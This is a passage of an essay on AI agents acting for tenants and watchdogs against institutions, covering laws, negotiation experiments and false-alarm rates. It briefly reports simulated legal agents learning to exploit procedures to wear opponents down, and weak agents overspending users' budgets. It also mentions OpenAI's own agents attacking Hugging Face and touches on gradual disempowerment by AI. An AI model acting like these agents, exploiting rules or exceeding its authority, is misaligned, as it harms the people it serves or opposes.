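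The mathematics is sound, but much depends on the institutions that issue and require the credentials. An issuer can refuse to give someone a credential, and people without identity papers are the most likely to go without. Poor people may rent theirs out. The issuer may also ask for more information than it needs. The company World scans people's irises to establish that each person is unique, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting the scans there. Once most people have a credential, a government could require one for every website, and a journalist's source would then leave a trail that a pseudonym could not reliably hide. European Union countries have to offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Using it is voluntary, and it can prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing the person's other details. But in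 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the signatures then planned for the wallet would let services link a person's visits to one another.

It seems sensible, then, to ask for no more identification than the task needs. An appeal needs a name, a public consultation needs at most proof that each participant is a different person, and reading a published rule needs no identification, whether the reader is a person or an agent.

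### Laws that force institutions to open up

Users would be in a much stronger position if the law required institutions to accept their agents. Several laws already do this in a narrow field.

| Law | Who has to open up | What an agent can get | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy law | Larger companies that hold personal data | Requests to see, delete or stop the sale of data | Covers data only |
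| EU payment services law | Banks | Account data, and payments from the account | The agent's provider needs official approval |
| EU Digital Markets Act, data portability | The largest platforms, called gatekeepers | The user's own data, continuously | No right to place orders or complain |
| EU Digital Markets Act, interoperability | Gatekeepers' operating systems and virtual assistants | The device features that the gatekeeper's own services use | Does not cover shops or other websites |
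| Competition law | Dominant companies | Whatever a court or authority orders | Slow and uncertain |

California's law is the most modest and perhaps the most instructive. It lets consumers appoint an "authorized agent" to make requests about their personal data. A company can ask for signed proof that the consumer authorized the agent, but it cannot refuse a request just because an agent made it. Consumer Reports, a non-profit, built an app called Permission Slip that relies on this right.

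The EU's payments law goes further, because it covers actions as well as data. If a customer consents, a bank must let an approved provider see the customer's account or make a payment, and cannot require the provider to sign a contract first. Banks raised the same objections about security and liability that Amazon raises now, which the law addressed by requiring supervision, insurance and strong login checks. This is the best model for the housing office, but approval costs money, which a payments company can afford more easily than a tenants' association. A public body other than the housing office should therefore run a cheap approval scheme for non-profit agents.

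The Digital Markets Act does more to help an agent obtain its user's data than to help it act for her. Amazon's marketplace falls under the Act, so a European shopper can have her order history sent continuously to an agent she has authorised, which could use it to show that the store keeps delivering late. But the Act does not say that Amazon must let the agent return the goods. Its interoperability duty applies to operating systems and assistants, and in January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify which Android features Google must share with rival AI services. An independent agent on a user's phone might benefit from that, but it would still have to get past the login page of every website it visited.

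Competition law could in theory reach further. In a case about Android Auto, Google's software for car displays, the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that a dominant company may break the law by refusing to make its platform work with another firm's app, even if that firm can survive without it. Security can justify a refusal. The app's maker first asked for access in 2018 and waited more than six years for the judgment. Authorities can act faster. In December 2025, while its investigation continued, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. American courts are more reluctant to make a company deal with its rivals.

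All these laws deal with companies, so a public office that rejects agents breaks none of them. Legislators could change that with a simpler law than the Digital Markets Act. They could extend the existing right to appoint a representative, so that an office has to accept a filing from software the claimant has authorised, on the same terms and deadlines as one she types herself.

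## Contests in which the institution has the stronger agents

Even if the law required a housing office to accept filings from a tenant's agent, the office could respond with its own agents. It could pay for better ones, run more of them and give them thousands of old cases to learn from. How much the tenant's agent would help her depends largely on whether extra computing power wins disputes, and researchers disagree about that.

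### Kulveit's argument

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that people lose influence over society bit by bit as AI takes over their roles in the economy and the state. In a paper on the subject, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors recommended developing AI delegates to advocate for people's interests. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit (2025) explained why he doesn't expect such delegates to be enough, even if every citizen had a loyal one.

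Kulveit begins with the fact that companies and states pursue goals too. Purely for illustration, he puts people's present share of influence at 60%, with 20% each for companies and states. Anyone who expects AI representatives to raise the people's share has to explain why companies and states would not get representatives as well. He finds it strange to hope for an AI that serves you while the AI companies and the US government have none that serve them.

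If everyone has agents, some will be much better than others. Citizens may all get some minimum, but whoever spends more on computing can buy more thinking about each dispute. A large company can already hire better lawyers than its customers, but Kulveit argues that AI would change the contest, because both sides currently depend on human brains. A company's thinking is now sometimes only as good as that of the best person working on the problem, whom a clever customer can outwit, and AI would remove this limit.

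Kulveit also considers a company whose agents are no cleverer than the customer's but more numerous. They would still have an advantage, because the company can design them to share information and follow one strategy. By contrast, the agents of forty-one tenants serve forty-one people, who may want different things. He concludes that personal representatives help at the margin, but that people also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens" to keep their power.

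Kulveit admits that the claim about computing power is the least certain part of the argument. He would bet on the company's expensive agent against his own cheap one, but he says the matter is unclear and needs a theory of how differences in thinking power affect bargains. His research group tried to study this experimentally but had to scale back the experiments almost to nothing for lack of money.

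### The case for a threshold

Lazar and Cuéllar replied to this worry that citizens need good enough tools, not the best ones. Their reply assumes that expertise matters a great deal up to a certain level and much less beyond it. For example, once the tenant's agent has filed the payslip, the office can't remove it from the record, however many agents it has. Sharp and colleagues likewise think a "good-enough" tier of agents may suffice for most basic uses where the gains from better models diminish.

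In a British court case, a freelancer used Garfield AI, a law firm that handles small debts with AI, to pursue a client who had not paid her. According to Lawyers Weekly's *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, she took the claim to trial, resisted a counterclaim and won. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*, she said she had feared that recovering the money would be too stressful, expensive and time-consuming. Garfield's co-founder stressed that AI had not replaced the barrister. The company publicised this case, and one success does not show how often such claims succeed.

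AI's basic legal knowledge no longer seems to be the obstacle. In an experiment described by the University of Copenhagen (2026), sixteen American law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions, then compared them with AI answers without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time. The two AI systems did about equally well, as they would if differences between models stopped mattering above some threshold of ability, but both came from Google, so this is weak evidence for such a threshold. The questions were also typical of those students ask a tutor, and nobody was arguing the other side.

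Kulveit can accept all this, since he expects citizens to have some minimum. He worries about cases where the other side can counter the payslip. If the office may raise new grounds for refusal at any time, its agents could search every form the tenant has submitted in ten years for a contradiction. The more computing power the office used, the more likely it would be to find one.

### What extra computing power would have to buy

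A simple formula for contests makes the disagreement precise. If the tenant spends x on her case and the office spends y, her chance of winning is

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r),

where r expresses how much extra spending helps. The formula is illustrative, and the values of r below are assumptions, not measurements. At r = 0, spending makes no difference and each side wins half the time. At r = 1, the chances are proportional to what each side spends.

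If the office spends 100 times as much as the tenant, she wins about 1% of the time at r = 1 and 39% at r = 0.1. Kulveit in effect expects r to be high, and supporters of the threshold argument expect it to be low. When r is low, most of her gain comes from taking part at all, because someone who spends nothing never wins.

The formula treats the two sides' cases as equally good. To allow for a tenant with a strong case, we can multiply her side by a factor m:

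p = m·x^r / (m·x^r + y^r).

The table uses m = 20 for a strong case, which would give the tenant a 95% chance of winning if both sides spent the same. It also shows what happens if 50 tenants pool their money for one test case, so that the office outspends them only two to one.

| Situation | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant, evenly balanced case | 1% | 9% | 39% |
| 50 tenants together, evenly balanced case | 33% | 41% | 48% |
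| One tenant, strong case | 17% | 67% | 93% |
| 50 tenants together, strong case | 91% | 93% | 95% |

A tenant with good evidence does well on her own if r is low, but at r = 1 she would lose five times out of six because of the office's spending. Pooling helps most when spending puts her at such a disadvantage. At r = 0.1 it adds only a few points, and it makes all 50 tenants depend on a single result.

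The office may also respond by spending more. If it was ready to spend 100 on each of 50 separate cases, it can put all 5,000 into the test case without increasing its budget. The tenants' chances in an evenly balanced case then fall back to 1% or 39%. But the office gains only if the extra money buys something useful. If a hearing lasts an hour and allows ten pages from each side, the office can do little with another 4,900.

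So the value of r depends partly on procedure. It is lower when submissions have a page limit, when the office must state all its reasons in the refusal letter, or when the tribunal collects the evidence itself. Legislators and courts set such rules. This brings the two arguments closer together, because a state of the kind Kulveit wants could adopt rules that let good-enough agents suffice in many more disputes.

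The gains from running more agents are also limited. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which larger teams of agents did better on complex tasks, especially the harder ones. But when the agents are very similar, their results increasingly overlap and each additional agent adds less. This would tend to keep r low for an office that only ran more copies of the same model, but would have less effect on one that combined different models, tools and data.

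### Experiments with unequal agents

Researchers have set stronger and weaker models against each other in several experiments since 2025. The differences in outcome range from a couple of per cent of the price to a large majority of the cases.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was the experiment closest to real life, and it had the lowest stakes. Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend and could not intervene once trading began. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In other versions, some employees were represented by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and others by Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold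 it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice that it was weaker. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the price once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. So a tenant probably could not make up for a poor agent with firmer instructions, and she might never learn that it was poor. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, so outsiders might have been less satisfied.

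In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and earned 7% to 14% less as sellers. On a house, 2% is thousands of dollars. The weakest models sometimes agreed to pay more than the user's budget, mostly when that budget was low. The models in this study are now old.

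In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller over how much to supply and at what price. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. But a better model did not always win against one from another company. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to leading models from OpenAI and Google.

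Their results also show something like a threshold. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that would lose their user money in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. Nearly all the bad contracts came from two older models that do not reason step by step before they answer. A tenant would therefore benefit a lot from avoiding a very weak model, and a simple program that checks every agreement against her limits would catch this kind of mistake.

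In Liang and Xu's negotiations, however, the ability to wait mattered more than the model. They told the agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each side as talks continued. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67% of the gains when only the buyer could wait without losing much, and about 26% when only the seller could. Switching which model was the seller moved the split by about 17 points, less than half as much. An office that loses nothing by waiting may therefore have a bigger advantage over a tenant with rent due than it would get from any better agent. An emergency payment while her appeal is pending could strengthen her bargaining position more than a better model would.

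A good average result can hide serious mistakes. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compared 13 models as negotiators and found that GLM-5.1 got the best terms in the deals it made but also committed critical violations.

A stronger model seems to have a bigger advantage in legal argument than in haggling over a price. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of different ability wrote arguments for each side, and AI judges in 20 set-ups decided who should win. Each model argued for both sides equally often, so the merits of the cases cancelled out. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, won between 63% and just over 90% of the time against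 GPT-4o, the weakest.

The outcome depended heavily on which AI model was the judge. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in 66% to 79% of cases when the judges were large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and in about 90% when the judge was a DeepSeek model. Some small models seemed hard to persuade only because they could not tell good arguments from bad ones. Reversing the order in which the two sides were presented changed the winner in 11% to 58% of cases. An authority that let an AI decide appeals would therefore have to check how much the result depended on the quality of each side's agent.

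These were deliberately hard cases. Suttle and Lillis expect competent decision-makers to get straightforward cases right whatever the parties argue, though they did not test this. A lost payslip should be straightforward, but a dispute over the meaning of "household" in the rent-support rules might not be, and the tenant's whole entitlement may depend on it.

An institution can also win by wearing its opponent down. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits in which each side's agent could demand documents, file motions or seek penalties against the other. It scored the agents partly on how much they raised the opponent's costs, put pressure on the timetable, and pushed for settlements when their own case was weak. An agent trained by trial and error inside the simulation won more often than one that relied on a language model alone. Sequences of procedural moves that exploited the rules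 emerged without anyone programming them. An office that handles thousands of appeals has far more material for such training than any tenant, even if both start from the same model.

None of these experiments measures r directly, because none gave the same model a large computing budget on one side and a small one on the other. Liang and Xu varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before each move, but always kept the amount equal for both sides. More reasoning led to quicker agreements and did not significantly change who got what.

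### How far apart the available models are

Sharp and colleagues divide inequality between users of agents into availability, quality and quantity. Availability includes whether a person can afford an agent, operate it and use it in her own language. Quality covers intelligence, speed, reliability, temperament, and access to tools and databases. Quantity is the number of agents someone can run at once. Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier technologies because a user can delegate whole tasks to many of them, and because her agents compete directly with other people's.

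In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest models on general sale. The leading AI companies also have stronger unreleased models, and they offer some versions with fewer safeguards only to approved organisations. The unreleased models hardly matter in a dispute with a housing office, which has to buy from the same companies as everyone else. They would matter in a dispute with one of the AI companies, or with a part of government that had early access.

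An agent whose model is some months behind the best may not be at a great disadvantage in an argument. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) measured how far agents built on five models could move a group's decision towards the wishes of the people they represented. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, from Chinese developers that usually release their models' weights, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The task was to divide a budget, and the result may not carry over to a lawsuit, but it is some evidence that citizens can manage without the very best model.

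Quality drops more sharply when a model has to be small. Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of one open-weight model and found that the larger ones got better deals both as buyers and as sellers. They worry about customers who bargain through a small model on their own device against a merchant's large model in a data centre. A tenant who keeps her agent on her phone so that no company holds her records could face the same disadvantage. She could avoid it if a tenants' association ran a larger open-weight model for its members.

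The gap in the number of agents is probably wider than the gap in their quality, because a subscription gives her one or a few agents, while the office can run as many as its budget allows. Sharp and colleagues list the difference between free and premium agents among the things researchers still need to track.

### Finding people with the same grievance

The tenants' best answer to an opponent with more agents is to combine their own, but first they have to find one another. Each tenant's agent could, with her permission, send a short notice to a register run by a tenants' association. The notice would name the office, the kind of decision, the stated reason and the month, but not the tenant. Once the register held twenty matching notices, it could alert the agents, and each agent would ask its user whether she wanted to contact the others. The association should check that each notice comes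 with a genuine refusal letter, so that the office can't enter an invented tenant and read the group's plans.

The tenants' evidence is more convincing when pooled. One missing payslip looks like an accident, and the office may suspect that the tenant never sent it, but forty-one missing payslips, each with a dated receipt, point to a fault in the office's filing. In the formula, this raises m for every member of the group. Tenants can also benefit from sharing good arguments. Suttle and Lillis had copies of the same model argue against each other and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin.

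Agents could then collect conditional promises. If a test case costs 2,000, each tenant could pledge a share that is due only if forty others also pledge. Each would pay about 49, and nobody would have to fear that going first means paying for the whole case alone. A tenant who stays out may still benefit from the ruling, so conditional promises do not solve the collective action problem.

The office can easily break up such a group by paying the tenant with the strongest case to settle, which ends the test case without a ruling that would help the rest. If her rent is overdue, an agent loyal only to her should probably tell her to accept. This is the coordination problem Kulveit describes, and better models would not remove it, because the agent's advice is correct for her. The office's agents never face this conflict, since they all work for the office.

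The group can make it easier for members to hold out. It could bring three test cases instead of one, or lend money from a common fund to a member who turns down an early offer. Given how much the ability to wait mattered in Liang and Xu's negotiations, putting enough in that fund to cover a few months' rent may help more than spending the same sum on computing.

### Who decides for the group

Suppose the office offers all forty-one tenants 80% of what it owes them, payable at once. Twenty-five need the money now, and sixteen would rather fight for the full amount. If the majority can bind everyone, sixteen people give up a fifth of what they are owed against their will. If each tenant can choose for herself, the sixteen who continue are a much weaker group. Either rule is defensible, but the tenants need to agree on one before the offer arrives, which the protesters in Gezi Park had not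 done.

When agents work out a common position among themselves, the result can depend on how each agent is instructed and when it speaks. In Anthis and colleagues' study of 5,947 simulated discussions, five agents at a time represented invented people and divided a budget among four priorities for AI policy. An agent brought the result closer to its person's wishes when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state those wishes in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Whether an agent argued analytically or with personal stories made no significant difference.

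In a tenants' group that worked like this, the people with the most stubborn agents would gain at the expense of the others. Once members noticed, they would all tell their agents to be stubborn. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, or having small committees of agents draft proposals for other committees to revise, but they have tested neither idea. A simpler option is for agents to collect everyone's minimum terms in confidence and explain the office's offer, and for the tenants themselves to vote. Lazar and Cuéllar's objection to collective decisions by agents would not apply, because the sixteen could see how they had lost.

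### Being represented and taking part

Anthis and colleagues also tested how people feel about being represented in this way. They recruited participants to match the American population, registered their hypotheses in advance, and analysed the answers of 746 people. Everyone tried three ways of dividing a budget among priorities for AI policy. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that represented invented people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for her in a similar discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed her and wrote the policy, also taking into account mock interviews with four invented people.

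On a ten-point scale, participants gave their own discussion an average of 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They considered the procedure about equally fair whether they or an agent spoke. This is encouraging for an association that cannot get forty-one people into a room, but the participants who spoke for themselves did so with machines. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare representation by an agent with a discussion among people, opinions split evenly. The study measured satisfaction, not whether anyone got a better result, and participants in *Project Deal* were satisfied with worse results.

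Some participants liked how accurately the agent had expressed their view. Others felt shut out, and one reported having "no agency in the discussion" despite the interview. People whose agents were less cooperative tended to be happier with being represented. A company that sells such agents would therefore have a reason to make them pushy, although a group of pushy agents may have more trouble reaching agreement.

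A deeper objection is that people who delegate politics lose the ability to do it. Anthis and colleagues found a small sign of this. People who took part directly changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 for those who had an agent take part for them. One would expect people to reconsider slightly more when they have to answer objections themselves. Tufekci's protesters are a larger example of the same loss, because they could gather a crowd without the months of shared work that teach people to settle disputes. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few other resources will probably depend on agents the most, so a price rise or a fault will hurt them most.

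This objection is weak against an agent that handles one tenant's appeal. Without the agent, she would most likely have given up, and losing her rent support would not have made her a more capable citizen. Direct participation can also be demanding, and one participant found it difficult to keep up with the AI agents. But the objection is strong against letting agents run the tenants' group, because the office has reason to fear the members' ability to act together. If the agents sort and draft while the members meet to vote on the offer, the tenants will know one another when the next batch of refusal letters arrives, and could organise again even if the association can no longer afford agents.

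## Agents for journalists, auditors and other watchdogs

Forty-one tenants who pool their refusal letters can show that the housing office loses documents. But they have no way of learning that the office also overpays the firm that stores those documents, because tenants don't see the payment records. Finding this out is a job for journalists, auditors and other watchdogs, and agents can do much of the reading. Agents can also produce more suspicions than a newsroom can check, and where wrongdoing is rare, most of those suspicions will be wrong.

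### From records to consequences

Watchdogs first have to obtain records. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes News Agent, an internal tool that the newspaper launched in July 2026 and that drafts freedom-of-information requests. A reporter who attended a workshop at the Howard Center, an American school of investigative journalism, now uses an agent to collect tax data, though several colleagues seem to have stopped using it after the workshop. People still have to know which records exist and contest refusals, often from offices already struggling with a surge of AI-written requests.

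The next job is to turn the records into usable data. In January 2026 the US Department of Justice released about three million pages on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in prison while facing sex-trafficking charges. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Times extracted the photographs embedded in those pages and had a model caption them, so that reporters could search pictures as well as text. The team also built a tool to detect pages the department had released more than once. Some copies had different redactions, so a name hidden in one was legible in another.

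An agent can also search documents for anything odd. *FieldGuide* (Hagar, 2026) gave an agent 38 documents from the Chicago police and several tasks, including finding five reporting leads. Three raters gave the leads an average of 3.6 out of 5 for quality when the agent could read the original files, compared with 2.7 and 2.4 when it used two search tools that showed it selected passages. The raters often disagreed and there were only five leads per method, but the result is plausible, since an agent that reads only what looks relevant will miss some surprises. Hagar found nine errors in 15 answers, none of them severe, and no invented sources. One account of an officer's use of force left out the officer's name.

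Verification still depends mostly on people. When ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used AI to find sexual misconduct cases in a set of documents, two reporters checked every result against licensing records. Agents are particularly bad at getting people to talk. Pachal (2026), in *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, describes an agent called Winnie that applied to his publication for work as an interviewer. Winnie had sent 113 emails to 63 organisations but had secured no interviews, and the only reply came from Pachal.

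Agents can write the resulting story. In *Data Journalist Agent* (2026), 53 people compared agent-written and human-written data stories without knowing which were which. The agent's main advantage was that readers could trace each claim to its evidence, while human journalists were better at finding an angle. Some outlets also let agents decide what to publish. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes Redazione Zero, an Italian site where no person approves the articles. Its publisher, who answers for any mistakes, has banned crime and court reporting, a prudent rule that also excludes much of what a watchdog does.

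Finally, someone has to take the findings to a body that can order a repayment, cancel a contract or prosecute. An agent can assemble the file, but the body must still choose to take up the case.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a city makes 100,000 payments a year and 1% of them, or 1,000, are improper. A system catches 90% of the improper payments and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 900 improper payments and 4,950 proper ones, so the share of flags that are right is

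900 / (900 + 4,950) ≈ 15%.

The system is fairly accurate, but proper payments outnumber improper ones by 99 to one, so even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms. The table shows the effect of changing one thing.

| Change | True flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| The system catches 99% of improper payments | 990 | 4,950 | 17% |
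| It wrongly flags only 0.5% of proper payments | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 10% of the payments are improper | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| An agent re-examines every flag | 810 | 990 | 45% |

The last row shows the result if an agent compares each flagged payment with the invoice and the contract, keeps 90% of the true flags and dismisses 80% of the false alarms. This loses 90 real cases but cuts the number of flags from 5,850 to 1,800. If a person needs two hours per flag, checking the original flags would occupy six or seven people for a year, and checking the remaining ones would occupy about two. The second check has to use different evidence, because an agent that rereads the same faulty spreadsheet will probably repeat the mistake.

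Auditors start with risky payments for the reason given in the fourth row. An opinion article in the Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine's State Audit Service monitored 12,191 public tenders in a year and found violations in about 8,000, or two-thirds. A random sample would presumably have contained far fewer violations.

The Times faced the same trade-off with its detector for repeated pages. At the setting it used, the detector found 86% of the duplicates, but only 28% of the pages it flagged were duplicates. At a stricter setting, 64% of the flagged pages would have been duplicates, but the detector would have found only 26% of the duplicates. The harm from false alarms was less obvious here. A search for new material skipped flagged pages, so it could have missed new pages that were wrongly flagged.

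If the city's newspaper published all 5,850 flags with names, it would cast suspicion on 4,950 payments that were in order. An American official who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In England, the publisher generally must prove that the statement was true or that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. A newspaper that knows most of its flags are wrong would have a weak defense under either rule.

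Calling the payments "suspicious" instead of "improper" would do little for public trust, since readers would soon learn that most of the newspaper's suspicions were unfounded. Officials can make this mistake too. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), an AI tool built for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, marked more than 2,000 Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cutting. ProPublica obtained the code and found it full of errors, some of which grossly inflated contract values.

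A claim about the total needs less checking than claims about individuals. The Times ran image-recognition models on 525,000 pictures made by the chatbot Grok and reported that at least 41% of its posts likely contained sexualised images of women, according to the Online News Association's *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. Such a finding can still hold when some pictures are misclassified, if reporters check a sample and allow for the error rate. The newspaper could likewise estimate how much the city misspends, without accusing anyone, by checking 400 random flags.

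### What happened after the flags

Brazil's members of Congress submit more than 20,000 expense claims a month (Cuducos and Córdova, 2019, *Rosie the Robot*). The claims are public, but nobody had time to read them all. In 2016 a crowdfunded group called Operação Serenata de Amor built Rosie, a machine-learning program that estimates the probability that each claim is irregular and lists the reasons. Volunteers reviewed the flagged claims and filed complaints through the access-to-information procedure, according to LATINNO's *Operation "Love Serenade"*. In early 2017 they reported more than 600 expenses by over 200 deputies. The project also posted suspicious claims on Twitter and invited the public to discuss them. Some deputies paid money back, but the volunteers had no power to make them.

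Digital Democracy, a database run by the Californian newsroom CalMatters, combines transcripts of hearings, donations, bills and votes in the state legislature. Its software suggests story ideas to reporters. In a review of more than a million votes, CalMatters (2024) found that Democrats, who control the legislature, voted "no" less than 1% of the time and often killed bills by not voting. CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill* describes one bill that had 22 senators as co-authors but died in committee when four others did not vote. The stories won an Emmy. The Almanac reports that lawmakers were still avoiding difficult votes a year later, and that a follow-up led several of them to promise to do better, though no rule required them to keep the promise.

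Ukrainian activists created Dozorro after the 2014 revolution, alongside Prozorro, an electronic public purchasing system that publishes its data in a form outside software can read. In 2018 Dozorro added a program that learns to rank tenders by risk, and left the final judgement to members of non-governmental organisations. The State Audit Service relied on 35 fixed warning signs, which fraudsters had easily learned to avoid, according to CMS's *The potential use of AI in public procurement processes in CEE*. In a first test, Dozorro's program found 26% more tenders with an unfairly chosen winner.

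When Dozorro finds a problem, it first asks the buyer to fix it, then goes to the auditors or the police if necessary. The state railway's price for masks fell by 99.5% after one investigation was published. An undated presentation by Dozorro lists more than 35,000 appeals to supervisory bodies and 3,700 "wins", or one for every nine or ten appeals. OECD OPSI, a collection of case studies on public-sector innovation, gives a much higher rate, with a third of cases resolved, but it counts only those that experts had reviewed.

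Criminal penalties were much rarer. Transparency International Ukraine, which runs Dozorro, says the police opened 41 criminal cases in 2023 after its appeals, 40 of them about inflated prices. By spring 2024 prosecutors had sent two to court, investigators had closed five after finding no crime, and 34 were still under investigation. Ukraine keeps no statistics on convictions in procurement cases. Opening a case there means little more than entering the allegation in a register, so the 41 cases are best counted as flags that the police took seriously.

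These projects began before language-model agents could do much. In a newer example, the Times's Epstein Files Engine, an agent did most of the searching. Between February and mid-June 2026, more than 100 journalists asked it roughly 4,500 questions. The agent wrote its own database queries and compared the results with what the Times and others had already published. At least 20 of roughly 60 detailed reports contributed to published stories. Most leads failed verification, and many of these were unproven allegations about living people. One story covered the departure of Goldman Sachs's top lawyer after her ties to Epstein emerged, but the released files may well have led to her departure without the agent.

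Agents did even more of the work at RuntimeWire, an American outlet that Kahn also describes. Its founder, Ryan Merket, noticed in a live conference transcript that OpenAI had disclosed an attack by more than 1,200 of its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He gave the transcript to his agents, which checked it against official material and records of earlier incidents. The story appeared about six minutes later, three hours before Wired's. But OpenAI had already revealed the incident on stage, so the agents did not uncover anything the company was hiding.

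Agents searching for hidden stories tend to find patterns that still need explaining. In 2026 Northwestern University ran a challenge in which teams used Claude to look for news in lobbying disclosures and congressional press releases. One entry, *FairGuard* (2026), found that a lobbying firm founded by a former head of NASA directs 39% of its filings at NASA and employs four officials who served under him. This may reflect improper influence or only the firm's expertise in space. A reporter would have to find out what the firm asked for and whether NASA agreed.

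### How the watched respond

An institution's simplest defence against scrutiny is to withhold the data, as Russia did with its polling-station footage. DOGE claimed to be exempt from public records laws. On 10 March 2025 a judge ordered it to begin giving records to a watchdog group, but by the following month it had delivered none, according to ZME Science's *Federal workers say they're being watched by AI*.

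An institution can also publish records in a form that hides important information. LAist reports that California's legislature marks every missed vote "NVR", for "no vote recorded". A senator who was ill looks the same in the record as one who was avoiding the question, so software that flags missed votes will raise false alarms about senators who were ill. Critics believe the legislature obscures the difference on purpose. Scanned pages can also cause false alarms, because a program may misread a figure and make an ordinary payment look suspicious.

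Per-page fees make bulk analysis expensive. At ten cents a page, three million pages would cost $300,000, even though electronic copies cost almost nothing to make. A reporter who wants one letter would barely notice the charge, but it would stop an agent from getting the full set of contracts it needs.

Lawsuits can be expensive for a watchdog even if it wins. The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing more than 40 libel cases when a car bomb killed her in 2017. A European Union directive adopted in 2024 lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded cases of this kind early, but it applies only to disputes with a cross-border element. Agents may make lawsuits against watchdogs more common, since a company can have them search every article about it for errors to sue over.

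Many wrongs leave no trace in public records, so watchdogs need people inside the institution who will talk. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI can now combine records about officials that were once kept in separate systems, which lets illiberal leaders find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. In April 2025, American federal workers said that AI was monitoring them for criticism of Donald Trump or Elon Musk. Watchdogs use similar techniques. A Times reporter had the Epstein Files Engine try to identify an anonymous document's author from the writing style, and an employer could do the same with a leaked memo.

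False alarms affect the search for leakers too. Suppose ten of an agency's 10,000 employees have leaked something, and a system with the same error rates as the one that checked payments screens them all. It flags nine leakers and about 500 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers cannot escape this problem. If they set a low threshold for flagging people, they punish too many innocent people and cause a backlash, and if they set a high one, they miss real threats.

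That is less reassuring than it seems, because a newspaper has to check its flags before it accuses anyone, whereas a leader who wants silence can transfer all 509 people or let it be known that the system exists. Each false alarm then frightens other employees. Nagawa concludes that the laws protecting civil servants' independence need updating for an age of abundant data. Watchdogs can also take precautions. ProPublica and the Texas Tribune transcribed sensitive recordings from the Uvalde school shooting with AI software on machines they controlled, so no outside AI company received them. A newspaper can describe a leaked document instead of publishing the file, in case the agency gave each employee a slightly different copy.

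### What a watchdog needs

A legal right to data has to cover its format as well as access to it. Prozorro's data are useful because outside software can read them, and the Justice Department published the Epstein files because a law required it to. A good law would let watchdogs request whole datasets, limit fees to the cost of copying, and set a deadline with a penalty for missing it. It would also require records to preserve important distinctions, such as whether a senator was absent or chose not to vote.

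A watchdog should decide how many flags to ask for based on how much staff time it has to check them. Two reporters with three months have about 900 hours, enough to check 450 payments at two hours each. They can expect to find about 70 real cases if they pick at random from the original flags, or about 200 if an agent has re-examined the flags first. They could also start with the largest sums. Paying for more flags wouldn't help them until they could hire a third reporter.

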